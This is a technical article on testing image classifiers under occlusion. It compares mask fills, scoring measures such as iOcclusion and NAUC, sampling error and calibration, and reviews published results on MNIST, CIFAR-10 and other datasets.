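An odd result supports the crossword explanation. With a black fill, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.181 when random patches were removed and 0.340 when the most important ones were removed first. Removing random patches should do less harm than removing the best evidence, unless the pattern of black patches itself does harm. The most important patches tend to lie together and form one dark area, whereas random ones form a grid. With layer masking, the scores were in the expected order, at 0.577 for random patches and 0.484 for the most important.

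The edges seem to matter most. When Balasubramanian and Feizi kept layer masking but replaced the neighbour averages with zeros, the average score over several kinds of region and removal order fell from 0.560 to 0.450. Painting the image grey scored 0.440.

They also found that the fill's colour sometimes biased the network towards a particular wrong class. With objects blacked out, the ResNet often labelled the prairie grouse as a black grouse, and the bee eater, a colourful bird, as a kite or a vulture. For sunglasses and obelisks, whose real colours are close to black or grey, the fill favoured the correct class instead. A mask cut to the object's outline also left a silhouette that the network could still recognise. Corner masks have the same outline in every image, so they don't reveal the object's shape, but their colour can still bias the prediction.

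Token dropping and layer masking are the best choices for measuring how much the lost pixels reduce accuracy. They are less suitable for predicting performance in use, because cameras don't produce images with missing pixels. Layer masking also requires changes to nearly every layer of the network, so a tester who can only send images to a finished classifier has to use a fill instead.

### Random colours, noise, blur and inpainting

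Changing the colour alone doesn't help much. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment using the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel, the results closely matched those for black. Random colours do prevent any single colour from pushing the whole test towards one class, as black did with the grouse. Noise breaks up the flat area but replaces it with a speckle that photographs rarely contain.

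Blur is milder because it keeps the region's general colours and has softer edges. Jain and colleagues found less bias with it, though the ResNet still showed some. However, they could still roughly make out an image's class after blurring all of it, so a classifier may score well because the object is still partly visible. The amount of blur also has to suit the image size. Their blurring window was 21 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, which corresponds to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

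Inpainting can put the hidden object back. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if a tester hides a dog's snout, a generative model may draw another one, giving the classifier evidence for the right label that it should not have had. The model can also draw the wrong thing, as in Lu's experiments with large hidden pieces. In either case, the score depends on both the inpainting program and the classifier.

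### Foliage, smoke and rubble

Real occluders have textures. Kay Gijzen's 2025 master's thesis, which presents an earlier version of the work in *OASIC*, gives the clearest figures on how much more these textures harm classification than plain grey does. Gijzen fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on 205 unobstructed photographs of tanks in 29 classes and tested it on 41 other photographs. He covered from 0% to 100% of each test image with smooth, cloud-like masks, filled with either grey or cut-outs of smoke, vegetation or rubble.

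| Fill | Average accuracy over all hidden fractions (%) | Overlap of saliency map with hidden area |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 36.46 | 37.45 |
| Smoke | 28.04 | 41.37 |
| Vegetation | 25.89 | 47.52 |
| Rubble | 23.88 | 47.20 |

The drop was 8 to 13 points larger with the textures than with grey. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The last column shows that more of this influence came from the occluder when it was vegetation or rubble, which may explain the larger drop. Smoke, which has little detail, falls in between on both measures.

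The test set is so small that one image changes the score of a single run by 2.4 points, and the difference between vegetation and rubble therefore means little. The larger gap between grey and the textures is more believable because the 2026 paper *OASIC* found it again on photographs of cars in 196 classes. In that paper, too, vegetation and rubble did more harm than smoke.

Both versions then try to recover the lost accuracy with a method that detects the occluder, paints it grey, estimates how much of the image it covers and passes the result to a network trained with a similar amount of grey. On the cars, this raised average accuracy by 23.7 points over a network trained only on clean images, and by 18.5 points over one trained on images with vegetation pasted in. On the tanks, the gains were 16.65 and 6.36 points.

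These gains don't show what grey paint achieves by itself, because the networks had also trained on grey masks. In the thesis, choosing a network by severity added little on average. A single network trained on 0–90% grey scored 41.78 with the same repainting, against 42.59 for the full method. At matched severities, a network trained with vegetation as the only texture nearly equalled the grey method on vegetation (39.19 against 39.47) but scored lower on smoke (35.46 against 43.69) and rubble (34.03 against 39.24).

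A test with a plain grey mask probably overestimates how well a classifier will cope with branches or debris. If the application has a known occluder, the test should use cut-outs of it, with the same cut-outs for every classifier. No cut-out should show an object from the classifier's own classes, because the image would then have two defensible labels.

| Fill | What can leak from the hidden region | What it adds | Best use |
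|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | No border on a black background, a dark shape elsewhere | MNIST |
| Dataset mean | Nothing | A flat patch, usually with visible edges | A standard fill for photographs |
| Random colour | Nothing | A flat patch, but no consistent colour | Checking for a colour effect |
| Noise | Nothing | Speckle | Imitating sensor or transmission faults |
| Blur | Rough colours and shapes | Soft, unfocused areas | Testing reduced detail, not full occlusion |
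| Inpainting | Nothing directly, but the program may redraw the object | Invented content | Testing a system that includes inpainting |
| Real texture | Nothing | Detail that competes with the object | Predicting performance in use |

### CIFAR-10 images that turned into trucks

*On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022) examines which wrong answers classifiers give when a rectangular mask covers part of an image. Marcu trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The basic version used ordinary images with the usual random crops and flips. The other three used MixUp, which blends two training images into one; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another; and FMix, which does the same with irregular shapes.

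For each class, Marcu counted how many test images the network wrongly assigned to it, first on clean images and then on masked ones, and took the difference. The basic and MixUp networks tended to misclassify the masked images as "truck", which Marcu attributes to the strong horizontal and vertical edges that trucks and rectangles share. If masking only removed evidence, one might expect the extra errors to spread over many classes.

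Two further results fit this explanation. When Marcu filled the rectangle with part of a photograph from another dataset, CIFAR-100, networks trained with one or three fixed irregular masks still mostly predicted "truck", so the effect doesn't require a flat colour. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, only the MixUp network had a visible bias under uniform patches. This may be because the pictures have black backgrounds, where a black patch adds fewer edges. Marcu doesn't claim to measure the bias exactly, and the counts aren't enough to compare the networks precisely.

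The bias makes masked accuracy an unfair comparison in her view. A network trained with CutMix has seen thousands of pasted rectangles and learned not to treat them as evidence. Part of its advantage may be this familiarity and not a better use of the visible pixels. She proposed a different score, iOcclusion, for masks that hide i% of the pixels:

iOcclusionᵢ = |A(trainᵢ) − A(testᵢ)| / |A(train) − A(test)|

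A is accuracy, and the subscript i marks the masked version of a dataset. The top line is the gap between training and test accuracy on masked images, and the bottom line is the same gap on clean images.

The score relies on a network usually doing better on images it trained on than on unseen ones. If the network can still use the visible pixels, it will recognise many of its training images under a moderate mask, and the accuracy gap will persist or grow. If the mask prevents this, accuracy will collapse on both sets and the gap will close. An artefact such as the truck-like edge should lower accuracy on both sets about equally, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should cancel much of its effect. Dividing by the clean gap adjusts for how well the network fitted its training data.

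With 30% of the pixels hidden, the two measures gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy under a rectangle (%) | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40.59 | 0.19 |
| MixUp | 52.64 | 0.56 |
| CutMix | 82.43 | 1.16 |
| FMix | 82.67 | 1.51 |
| One fixed irregular mask | 53.50 | 0.63 |
| Three fixed irregular masks | 66.43 | 1.45 |

Masked accuracy and iOcclusion put the first four rows in the same order, though CutMix and FMix are nearly tied on accuracy and further apart on iOcclusion. The network in the last row was trained on irregular masks but remained sensitive to rectangles, so its masked accuracy is 16 points below CutMix's. On iOcclusion, it does better than CutMix and comes close to FMix. Marcu takes this as evidence that iOcclusion reveals robustness that the rectangle's edges had obscured.

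The two columns use different masks, so some of the difference between them may come from the masks and not the formula. For iOcclusion, Marcu hid the i% of pixels that Grad-CAM, a method that computes a saliency map from the network's gradients, ranked most important. She also tried rectangular and random irregular masks and concluded that the choice of mask was of secondary importance, though random masks made the results noisier. Grad-CAM masks also depend on the classifier, so a tester who wants an occlusion test in the strict sense should use preset masks with the formula.

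An example shows a more basic difficulty. Suppose four classifiers all score 100% on clean training images and 95% on clean test images, a gap of 5 points.

| Classifier | Masked training accuracy (%) | Masked test accuracy (%) | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 59 | 0.2 |
| B | 98 | 90.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 100 | 95 | 1.0 |
| D | 100 | 80 | 4.0 |

A and B behave as Marcu intended, and B deserves its higher score. But C loses nothing under the mask and scores only 1, while D loses 15 points on new images and scores 4. A score above 1 means that the mask widened the gap, which can happen because the classifier has memorized its training images well. A higher score is therefore not always better, at least above 1.

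Marcu's experiment with random labels shows how the same property can be useful. She trained networks on CIFAR-10 after shuffling the labels, so they could only memorise, and their accuracy on test images was at chance. With half of each image hidden, masked test accuracy was about 10% with or without FMix training. On iOcclusion, which she reports here on a larger scale, the FMix network scored 47.9 and the basic one 14.6. Only iOcclusion detects that FMix made the memorised images easier to recognise when partly covered, though neither network is useful for classifying new photographs.

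The score is also unstable when the clean gap is small. An MNIST classifier with 100% training accuracy and 99.5% test accuracy has a gap of half a percentage point, or 50 test images. If a retrained copy makes ten fewer mistakes on clean test images and behaves identically on masked ones, its iOcclusion rises by a quarter. The score is undefined when there is no gap. Computing it also requires the training images, which many developers don't release.

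iOcclusion is useful as a second check when the training data are available and training and test accuracy on clean images differ by at least a few points. The four accuracies used to compute it are more informative than the ratio itself, so testers should report them too. Marcu's count of wrong answers is easier to apply, since it needs only the test set and shows the artefact directly.

### Running two fills and counting the wrong answers

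No single fill is neutral for every classifier, so the practical solution is to run the test with at least two and check whether the conclusion holds. On MNIST, black and mid-grey make a good pair, because black adds almost nothing to the image and grey adds a conspicuous square. On CIFAR-10, the first fill can be the dataset mean. The second should differ in its edges as well as its colour, since any two solid colours leave the same rectangular outline. One option is to borrow the padding step from layer masking and use averages of neighbouring pixels to fill the whole hidden region of the input image, working inwards from its border. This softens the edge and uses none of the hidden pixels, but Balasubramanian and Feizi repeat the padding at every layer, so their results don't carry over to this shortcut.

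Everything else must stay the same between the two runs: the images, the masks and the classifier. The tester then calculates, for each class k and each fill,

gain(k) = W_masked(k) − W_clean(k)

where W(k) is the number of test images from other classes that the classifier labels k. Suppose that masking raises the number of errors on CIFAR-10 from 500 to 2,500. If the 2,000 extra errors were spread evenly, each class would gain 200. If "truck" gains 1,200, the tester should look at where those images came from.

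An uneven count can have causes other than the fill. Hiding a dog's head may produce extra "cat" answers because the rest of the two animals looks similar. But if the classifier labels frogs, birds and ships all as trucks, the rectangle is the only thing the images have in common. The second fill helps to confirm the cause. If a class gains answers under one fill but not the other, the fill is causing the gain.

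In MNIST, a black 4×4 mask in the corner normally leaves the image unchanged, because the corner is already black. If a grey mask in the same place lowers accuracy, the lost pixels can't be the cause, and the size of the drop shows how strongly the classifier reacts to the grey square.

If accuracy is similar with the two fills and no class shows a suspicious gain, the drop in accuracy is most likely due to the lost pixels. If accuracy differs, the tester should report both figures with the exact fill values, and call one classifier more robust than another only if it is more accurate with both fills.

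## Scoring and reporting an occlusion test

An occlusion test produces a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per image and one column per mask. The usual scores summarize this table in different ways, so which of two classifiers ranks higher can depend on the score used.

Let rᵢₖ be 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly under mask k, and 0 otherwise. With N images, the accuracy under mask k is

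aₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢₖ

and a₀ stands for clean accuracy.

### The basic scores in an invented test

In an invented example, a ten-class classifier has a clean accuracy of 90% on 10,000 images. Its accuracy is 78% with the top-left quadrant hidden, 80% with the top-right, 70% with the bottom-left and 72% with the bottom-right. For 52% of the images, the classifier is right under all four masks.

| Score | Formula for K masks | Value | Meaning |
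|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over masks | M = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ | 75% | Accuracy if every mask is equally likely |
| Lowest single-mask accuracy | L = minₖ aₖ | 70% | Accuracy at the most damaging position |
| Worst-of-set accuracy | W = (1/N) Σᵢ minₖ rᵢₖ | 52% | Share of images that survive every mask |
| Drop from clean accuracy | D = a₀ − M | 15 points | Accuracy lost to masking |
| Retained share | R = M / a₀ | 83% | Masked accuracy relative to clean accuracy |

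The worst-of-set accuracy can't be worked out from the accuracies under the separate masks. The classifier fails on 22%, 20%, 30% and 28% of the images under the four masks, which adds up to exactly 100%. If no image failed twice, every image would fail once and the worst-of-set accuracy would be 0%. If all the failures fell within the 30% of images that fail with the bottom-left quadrant hidden, the other 70% would survive every mask. In general,

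max(0, 1 − Σₖ(1 − aₖ)) ≤ W ≤ L

If failures under different masks were independent, the share of images that pass under every mask would be 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.72, or 31%. The example's 52% is higher because the failures are concentrated on certain images. The 48% of images that fail at least once fail under 2.1 masks on average.

The mean depends heavily on which masks are used. Adding four small corner masks, each with 90% accuracy, would raise it from 75% to 82.5% without any change in the classifier. The mean also hides the 10-point difference between the best and worst quadrants.

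The lowest single-mask accuracy shows that difference, but it's biased downward on a small test set, because the lowest of several noisy figures is usually low partly by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy were 75% under all four masks and its errors were independent, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 70.5% on 100 images and 74.6% on 10,000.

Worst-of-set accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds masks, so figures from mask lists of different lengths aren't comparable. It also covers only the masks on the list. An image classified correctly with each of the four quadrants hidden may still be misclassified when a mask moves by a few pixels.

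The drop in accuracy is a net figure. A 20-point drop with the bottom-left quadrant hidden could mean that 22% of the images went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right.

Both the drop and the retained share can look excellent for a useless classifier. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" scores 10% with or without masks, so its drop is zero and its retained share is 100%. It helps to subtract the chance level from both accuracies before dividing. The retained share in the invented test is then (75 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 81%, while the "cat" program's is 0/0, which is undefined because the program had no accuracy above chance to retain. Like iOcclusion, relative corruption error (a classifier's extra errors divided by a reference classifier's) should be reported with the raw accuracies.

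### When the less accurate classifier looks more robust

Suppose a second invented classifier has a clean accuracy of 80% and a mean masked accuracy of 72%. It loses 8 points and retains 90% of its clean accuracy, while the first loses 15 points and retains 83%. The second looks more robust on both measures, but the first is more accurate with and without masks. The first is therefore the better choice for such images.

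The same conflict appears in two of the networks that Kassaw and colleagues tested on real occlusions, VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and ViT-B (a transformer).

| Object hidden | VGG-16 accuracy (%) | VGG-16 retained (%) | ViT-B accuracy (%) | ViT-B retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | – | 67.4 | – |
| Up to half | 67.4 | 89 | 66.3 | 98 |
| More than half | 55.4 | 73 | 61.4 | 91 |

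When up to half of the object is hidden, VGG-16 has higher accuracy, but ViT-B has a higher retained share. ViT-B leads on both measures when more than half is hidden. The middle row is weak evidence about accuracy because each level has only 184 images, so the 1.1-point difference is two images. The levels also contain different photographs, so the retained shares partly reflect how hard each set was. Applying preset masks to the same images avoids this problem.

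### Accuracy as more of the image disappears

A tester who uses several mask sizes can plot accuracy against the hidden fraction and summarise the curve by the area under it. Let A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ be the accuracies at hidden fractions h₀ = 0 < h₁ < … < hₙ. The normalised area under the curve, or NAUC, is

NAUC = [Σᵢ (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)·(Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2] / [A₀·hₙ]

with the sum running from i = 0 to n − 1. This is the average accuracy over the tested range, divided by clean accuracy. A classifier whose accuracy never changes scores 1.

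The score depends heavily on the range of occlusion tested. Suppose accuracy is 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10% with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the image hidden. Over the whole range, the average accuracy is 50% and the NAUC is 0.56. If the tester stops at 50% hidden, the same classifier averages 72.5% and scores 0.81. With a plain fill, the last point on the full curve provides no information about the classifier, because every fully masked image is identical and gets the same answer. A steady decline and a sudden collapse can also produce the same area, so a report should include the curve.

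*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* uses the normalized area under the curve (NAUC) from 0 to 100% hidden, in steps of 5%. Its printed formula adds up one more interval than it divides by. This is presumably a mistake, since the paper also states that constant accuracy gives a score of 1. Dividing by the number of intervals corrects it. *OASIC* gives no formula or divisor for its area score, so the reader has to infer what its gain of 23.7 means, presumably points of average accuracy.

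The CLIP paper also shows how much dividing by clean accuracy can matter. It compared a model not trained on the military vehicles with two trained versions, and covered the test images with small grey discs imitating snow. The last column below multiplies the first two to recover the average accuracy.

| Training on the vehicles | Clean accuracy (%) | NAUC (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
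| None | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| Final layer only | 84.0 | 36.0 | 30.2 |
| Whole network | 93.3 | 44.5 | 41.5 |

The untrained model comes first on NAUC and last on average accuracy. The fully trained model was at least as accurate as the untrained one at every level of snow, so its lower NAUC comes entirely from dividing by its higher clean accuracy. The model with only its final layer trained also scored lower than the untrained model at 30% hidden, with 43.1% against 49.1%. The paper attributes that model's low NAUC partly to the division by clean accuracy. Reporting the undivided average next to NAUC would help show whether a low NAUC comes from the division, from poor accuracy on occluded images, or from both.

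### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

SE = √(a(1 − a)/N)

For an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.43 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 points on either side of the measured accuracy. On 100 images, the standard error and the interval are ten times as large.

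The mean over four quadrants uses 40,000 predictions, and putting that N into the formula gives a standard error of 0.22 points. This is usually too small, because an image that fails under one mask is more likely to fail under another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may be about one passage, by treating each group of related results as a cluster. In an occlusion test with the same number of masks per image, this amounts to averaging each image's results and computing the standard error of those 10,000 averages.

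Suppose that, in the invented test, 52% of the images fail under no masks, 18% under one, 14% under two, 10% under three and 6% under four. The clustered standard error of the mean is then 0.32 points, about one and a half times the naive figure. In one of Miller's real examples, which used 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the naive one.

A tester comparing two classifiers should test both on the same images with the same masks. Kassaw and colleagues call a shared set of images crucial because some images are much harder to classify than others. If the mask positions are random, the tester should save and reuse them so that neither classifier gets easier masks by chance.

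Sharing the images also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that classifiers A and B score 75% and 74% under one quadrant mask on 10,000 images. Treating the scores as independent gives the 1-point difference a standard error of 0.62 points, too large to rule out chance. But the two classifiers agree on most images, and only the disagreements affect the difference. If b is the share of images that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right, the standard error is

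SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/N)

With b = 6% and c = 5%, this comes to 0.33 points, so the difference is three standard errors from zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice because it adds precision without extra data. When the test uses several masks, the tester takes the difference between the two classifiers' averages on each image and computes the standard error of those differences.

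### Variation between training runs

Retraining a network with a different random seed can change its test accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

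Little of this variation between runs reflected real differences in quality. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. If a tester trains ten copies and reports the best one, its lead over the others is therefore mostly luck.

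Accuracy may vary more between training runs on masked images than on clean ones. Jordan found much larger differences between runs on test images that didn't resemble the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The study didn't include an occlusion test, but masked images are also unlike ordinary training images.

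The tester should report variation between training runs separately from sampling error. If five trained copies of a network have mean masked accuracies of 74.1, 75.3, 75.9, 74.6 and 75.1%, the average is 75.0% and the standard deviation is 0.69 points. Training more copies gives a more precise average for the training method, but the sampling error remains because all the copies are tested on the same images. The tester needs both figures to claim that one training method beats another, but only the sampling error for a claim about one finished network.

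### Confidence under a mask

Accuracy measures only whether the top label is correct. Most classifiers also convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a mask can make these probabilities unreliable even when the top label stays the same.

**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001. The tester averages it over all images. A rise in the average means that the correct labels are getting less probability, but a few confident mistakes can cause most of it. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 75% of masked images, always with p = 0.9. When they are wrong, p is always 0.2 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so their average NLLs are 0.48 and 1.81.

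Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, prove a result that separates two causes of a rise. For a test set with ten equally common classes, it can be rearranged as

average NLL = ln 10 − I + C

Here, *I* is the information that the classifier's output carries about the label, and *C* is the calibration error, the mismatch between the classifier's stated probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. Masking can lower *I* because it removes pixels, and it can also raise *C*.

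**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, measures the mismatch in another way. The tester sorts the images into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted label, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of images in bin b. Suppose the invented classifier's average confidence is 92% on clean images and 88% under the masks. Its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 75%, so its overconfidence has grown from 2 points to 13, and the ECE must be at least that large in each case. A rise in ECE can also mean underconfidence, so the tester should report average confidence minus accuracy as well.

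A low ECE doesn't mean a classifier performs well under occlusion. A program that gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for classification. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) makes the same point about any predictor that always outputs the class frequencies.

ECE also depends on how it is calculated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that binned estimates are biased and that the number of bins is critical. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), ECE falls as the number of data points grows, even when calibration is unchanged. Comparing 10,000 clean predictions with 40,000 pooled masked ones would therefore favour the masked set. The tester should compute ECE separately for each mask, using the same bins each time.

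Decker and colleagues measured C for ImageNet classifiers after replacing pixels with zeros. C tended to grow with the hidden fraction for most of the networks, but for ResNet-50 it was worst when little was hidden. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant fitted on clean images, the highest error at any hidden fraction fell from 0.418 to 0.181 for ResNet-50 but rose from 0.262 to 0.306 for a vision transformer. With a separate constant for each range of hidden fractions, the highest error fell to about 0.01 for both.

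Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so none of these corrections changes a predicted label. The tester can use this to find out why NLL rose. If a constant fitted on separate masked images removes most of the rise, the main problem was calibration. The rest of the rise is mostly due to lost information, though a single constant may not remove all of the calibration error.

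### What to report

Another tester should be able to rebuild the masked images from the report and get the same scores. The entries below complete the invented example. Brackets show standard errors, in points.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset and split | CIFAR-10, all 10,000 test images |
| Image size | 32×32, not resized |
| Mask coordinates | Four 16×16 squares: rows 0–15 or 16–31, columns 0–15 or 16–31 |
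| Hidden fraction | 25% of the image; share of the object not measured |
| Fill | 0, applied after normalization (the dataset mean) |
| Masking during training | None |
| Clean accuracy | 90% (0.30) |
| Accuracy per position | Top left 78% (0.41), top right 80% (0.40), bottom left 70% (0.46), bottom right 72% (0.45) |
| Combined scores | Mean 75% (0.32), worst-of-set 52% (0.50) |
| Number of runs | One trained network, tested once |

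If the program enlarges the images, the report should state whether the program applies the masks before or after enlarging them. Masking during training is easy to overlook because it can be part of an ordinary training recipe. For example, Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks were trained on images with 12-pixel squares cut out, although the study was not about occlusion.

The most useful addition is the table of right and wrong answers itself, which lets other researchers compute any of the accuracy scores and make a paired comparison with their own classifier. For 10,000 images, with one clean column and four masked ones, the table is about 6 kilobytes.

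## What published tests found on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and larger images

No standard benchmark appears to report accuracy with each corner or quadrant hidden. One of the closest tests keeps only a small patch from a corner of the image. Another puts an obstacle in a randomly chosen corner and pools the results across corners. Most of the others use stripes, grids, centre squares or real obstacles.

### Classifying a photograph from one corner

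Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, in effect ran a corner-mask test in reverse. They fine-tuned four convolutional networks on whole images from eight datasets of crops, weeds and flowers, then gave each network only a 20×20 patch, cut from one of the four corners or the centre and enlarged to the network's input size. Such a patch would cover 0.8% of a 224×224 image. If the patches held only irrelevant background, accuracy should have fallen to chance.

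It stayed above chance on six of the eight datasets. The table gives averages over the four networks and, for the patches, over the five positions.

| Dataset | Chance (%) | Whole image (%) | Patch only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 |
| Cassava | 20.0 | 71.3 | 33.6 |
| Sugarcane | 9.1 | 77.5 | 16.9 |
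| PlantVillage | 6.7 | 87.5 | 12.9 |
| Oxford 102 Flower | 1.0 | 86.2 | 1.7 |
| PlantDoc | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 |

For two of the four networks, the high scores without the plant in the WeedCrop row apparently came from the class frequencies. A network that gives the same answer for every patch scores whatever share of the images belongs to that class, which can be far above 50% when the classes are unequal. Dalal and colleagues checked for this by cutting every class down to the size of the smallest. The two networks then had an accuracy of almost exactly 50% on WeedCrop and an average precision of about 25%. (Precision is the share of a class's predicted images that really belong to it.) A network that always gives one answer would produce these figures, because its precision is 50% for the class it names and counts as 0 for the other, so the two networks had apparently stopped distinguishing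 the patches. The result for DeepWeeds also fell to about chance after balancing.

OpenSprayer, a set of images taken from a spraying platform, gives the best evidence that small patches can carry information about the label. All four networks stayed clearly above chance on it after balancing. Their patch accuracies on the original test set ranged from 58.4% to 80.6%, depending on the network and the patch's position. On a dataset like this, a corner mask could lower accuracy even when the object is fully visible, because the mask removes background that the network learned to use. But the centre patch may include part of the plant, so the averages don't measure background alone.

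Class frequencies don't skew masked accuracy on CIFAR-10, because its test set has 1,000 images of each class. On datasets with uneven classes, a masked accuracy well above 1/K for K classes may only mean that the network defaults to the most common label.

### MNIST with a second digit in the corner

In *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026) tested a preprocessing filter that imitates spiking neurons and astrocytes, which are cells that regulate signals between neurons. They converted MNIST images to pure black and white. To occlude a test image, they shrank a second test digit, placed it in a random corner and added the two images, capping pixel values at 1.

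This is an unusual occlusion because the mask has the shape of the second digit's strokes and the fill is white. It can only add ink, unlike a black mask, which can only erase it. The second digit also belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so if it is large, the image has two defensible labels.

The paper's main comparison uses 50% occlusion, but the mask, a shrunken digit, hides far less than half of the image. If the percentage refers to the side of the digit's frame, the frame measures 14×14 pixels and fills one quadrant. Only about a fifth of an MNIST image's pixels carry ink, so the digit covers roughly 5% of the image. The paper also describes the percentage as a share of the image's area, which would make the figure closer to 10%.

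The researchers trained the networks on 750 images per class, without second digits, but with each training digit randomly shrunk and moved. With digits shrunk to anywhere between 10% and 100% of their original size, the accuracies at 50% occlusion were:

| Preprocessing | Convolutional network (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 68 |
| Filter trained on all ten digits | 72 | 74 |
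| Filter trained on five digits, tested on those five only | 87 | 87 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because it covers 1,250 test images from the five classes that the filter had memorised, while the other rows cover 2,500 images from all ten. The difference between the first two rows is therefore a fair estimate of the filter's benefit: 17 points for the convolutional network and 6 for the transformer.

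Narrowing the range of digit sizes in training helped the transformer more than the filter did. Without the filter, its accuracy rose to 77% when training digits kept at least 40% of their size and to 82% when they kept at least 65%. The convolutional network scored 54% with the 40% limit, almost the same as before. One reason for the transformer's gain may be that the widest range shrinks some digits to 2×2 pixels, too small for anyone to read. Another may be that training on half-size digits in all positions teaches a network to recognize the kind of digit that the test places in the corner, so it may output the obstacle's label. Counting how often each network gives that label would show whether the second explanation is right.

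### MNIST behind stripes and grids

Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026) reported the fullest set of MNIST figures in *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, which extended their 2025 stripe test. They compared LeNet-5 with BorderNet, which adds four filters to the start of LeNet-5. Each filter is a 7×7 grid of zeros crossed by a 3-pixel-wide stripe of ones. The stripes run horizontally, vertically and along the two diagonals, imitating cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles.

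They trained both networks on clean digits only and tested them under black diagonal stripes and black square grids, averaging 100 runs. While stripes of width w and spacing s hide about w/(w + s) of the image, a grid leaves only the squares between its bars visible, so it hides about

1 − (s/(w + s))²

The table uses these formulas for the hidden fractions.

| Width, spacing (pixels) | Hidden by stripes | LeNet-5 (%) | BorderNet (%) | Hidden by grid | LeNet-5 (%) | BorderNet (%) |
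|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 97.4 | 97.4 | 75% | 88.2 | 85.9 |
| 2, 4 | 33% | 93.9 | 96.0 | 56% | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| 3, 3 | 50% | 78.8 | 83.9 | 75% | 38.4 | 41.2 |
| 4, 1 | 80% | 57.3 | 63.0 | 96% | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 35.4 | 31.3 | 84% | 25.0 | 19.8 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 17.8 | 24.2 | 75% | 37.2 | 36.6 |

Three of the stripe patterns hide half of the image, yet LeNet-5's accuracy under them ranges from 97.4% to 17.8%. LeNet-5 was also far more accurate with 80% of the image hidden by 4-pixel stripes than with 50% hidden by 10-pixel stripes. The width of the stripes matters more here than the area they cover, probably because a wide stripe can remove a pen stroke that a narrow one would only interrupt.

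With wide stripes, position matters too. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels fits into a 28-pixel image less than one and a half times. A grid with 10-pixel bars and gaps can hide from 59% to 87% of the image, depending on where it starts, and its gaps may fall on the digit or beside it. This may be why LeNet-5 scored higher under the 10-pixel grid than under the 10-pixel stripes, although the grid should hide more.

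BorderNet is more accurate than LeNet-5 under some occlusion patterns, but its advantage is less general than the paper's conclusion suggests. Coutinho and colleagues report a consistent improvement except under severe occlusion. On MNIST, BorderNet's average accuracy is higher under seven of the twelve stripe patterns they list, lower under four and the same under one. Among the twelve grids, it is higher under six and lower under six. It is lower even under the 1-pixel grid, where LeNet-5 still scored 88.2%, so severe occlusion doesn't explain all the exceptions. The largest gain on MNIST is 9 points, under the grid with 2-pixel bars and 4-pixel gaps. On EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, BorderNet raised accuracy from 41.2% to 60.3% under stripes 5 pixels wide and 3 apart.

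The filters probably help by adding up pixels along a short line, which carries a stroke across a narrow gap. Their shape also seems to matter, because in the 2025 study by Coutinho et al., BorderNet also did better than a network with four random filters of the same size, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The "improvement" column in the 2026 tables gives BorderNet's accuracy as a percentage of LeNet-5's, so an entry of 105.9% means a relative gain of 5.9%.

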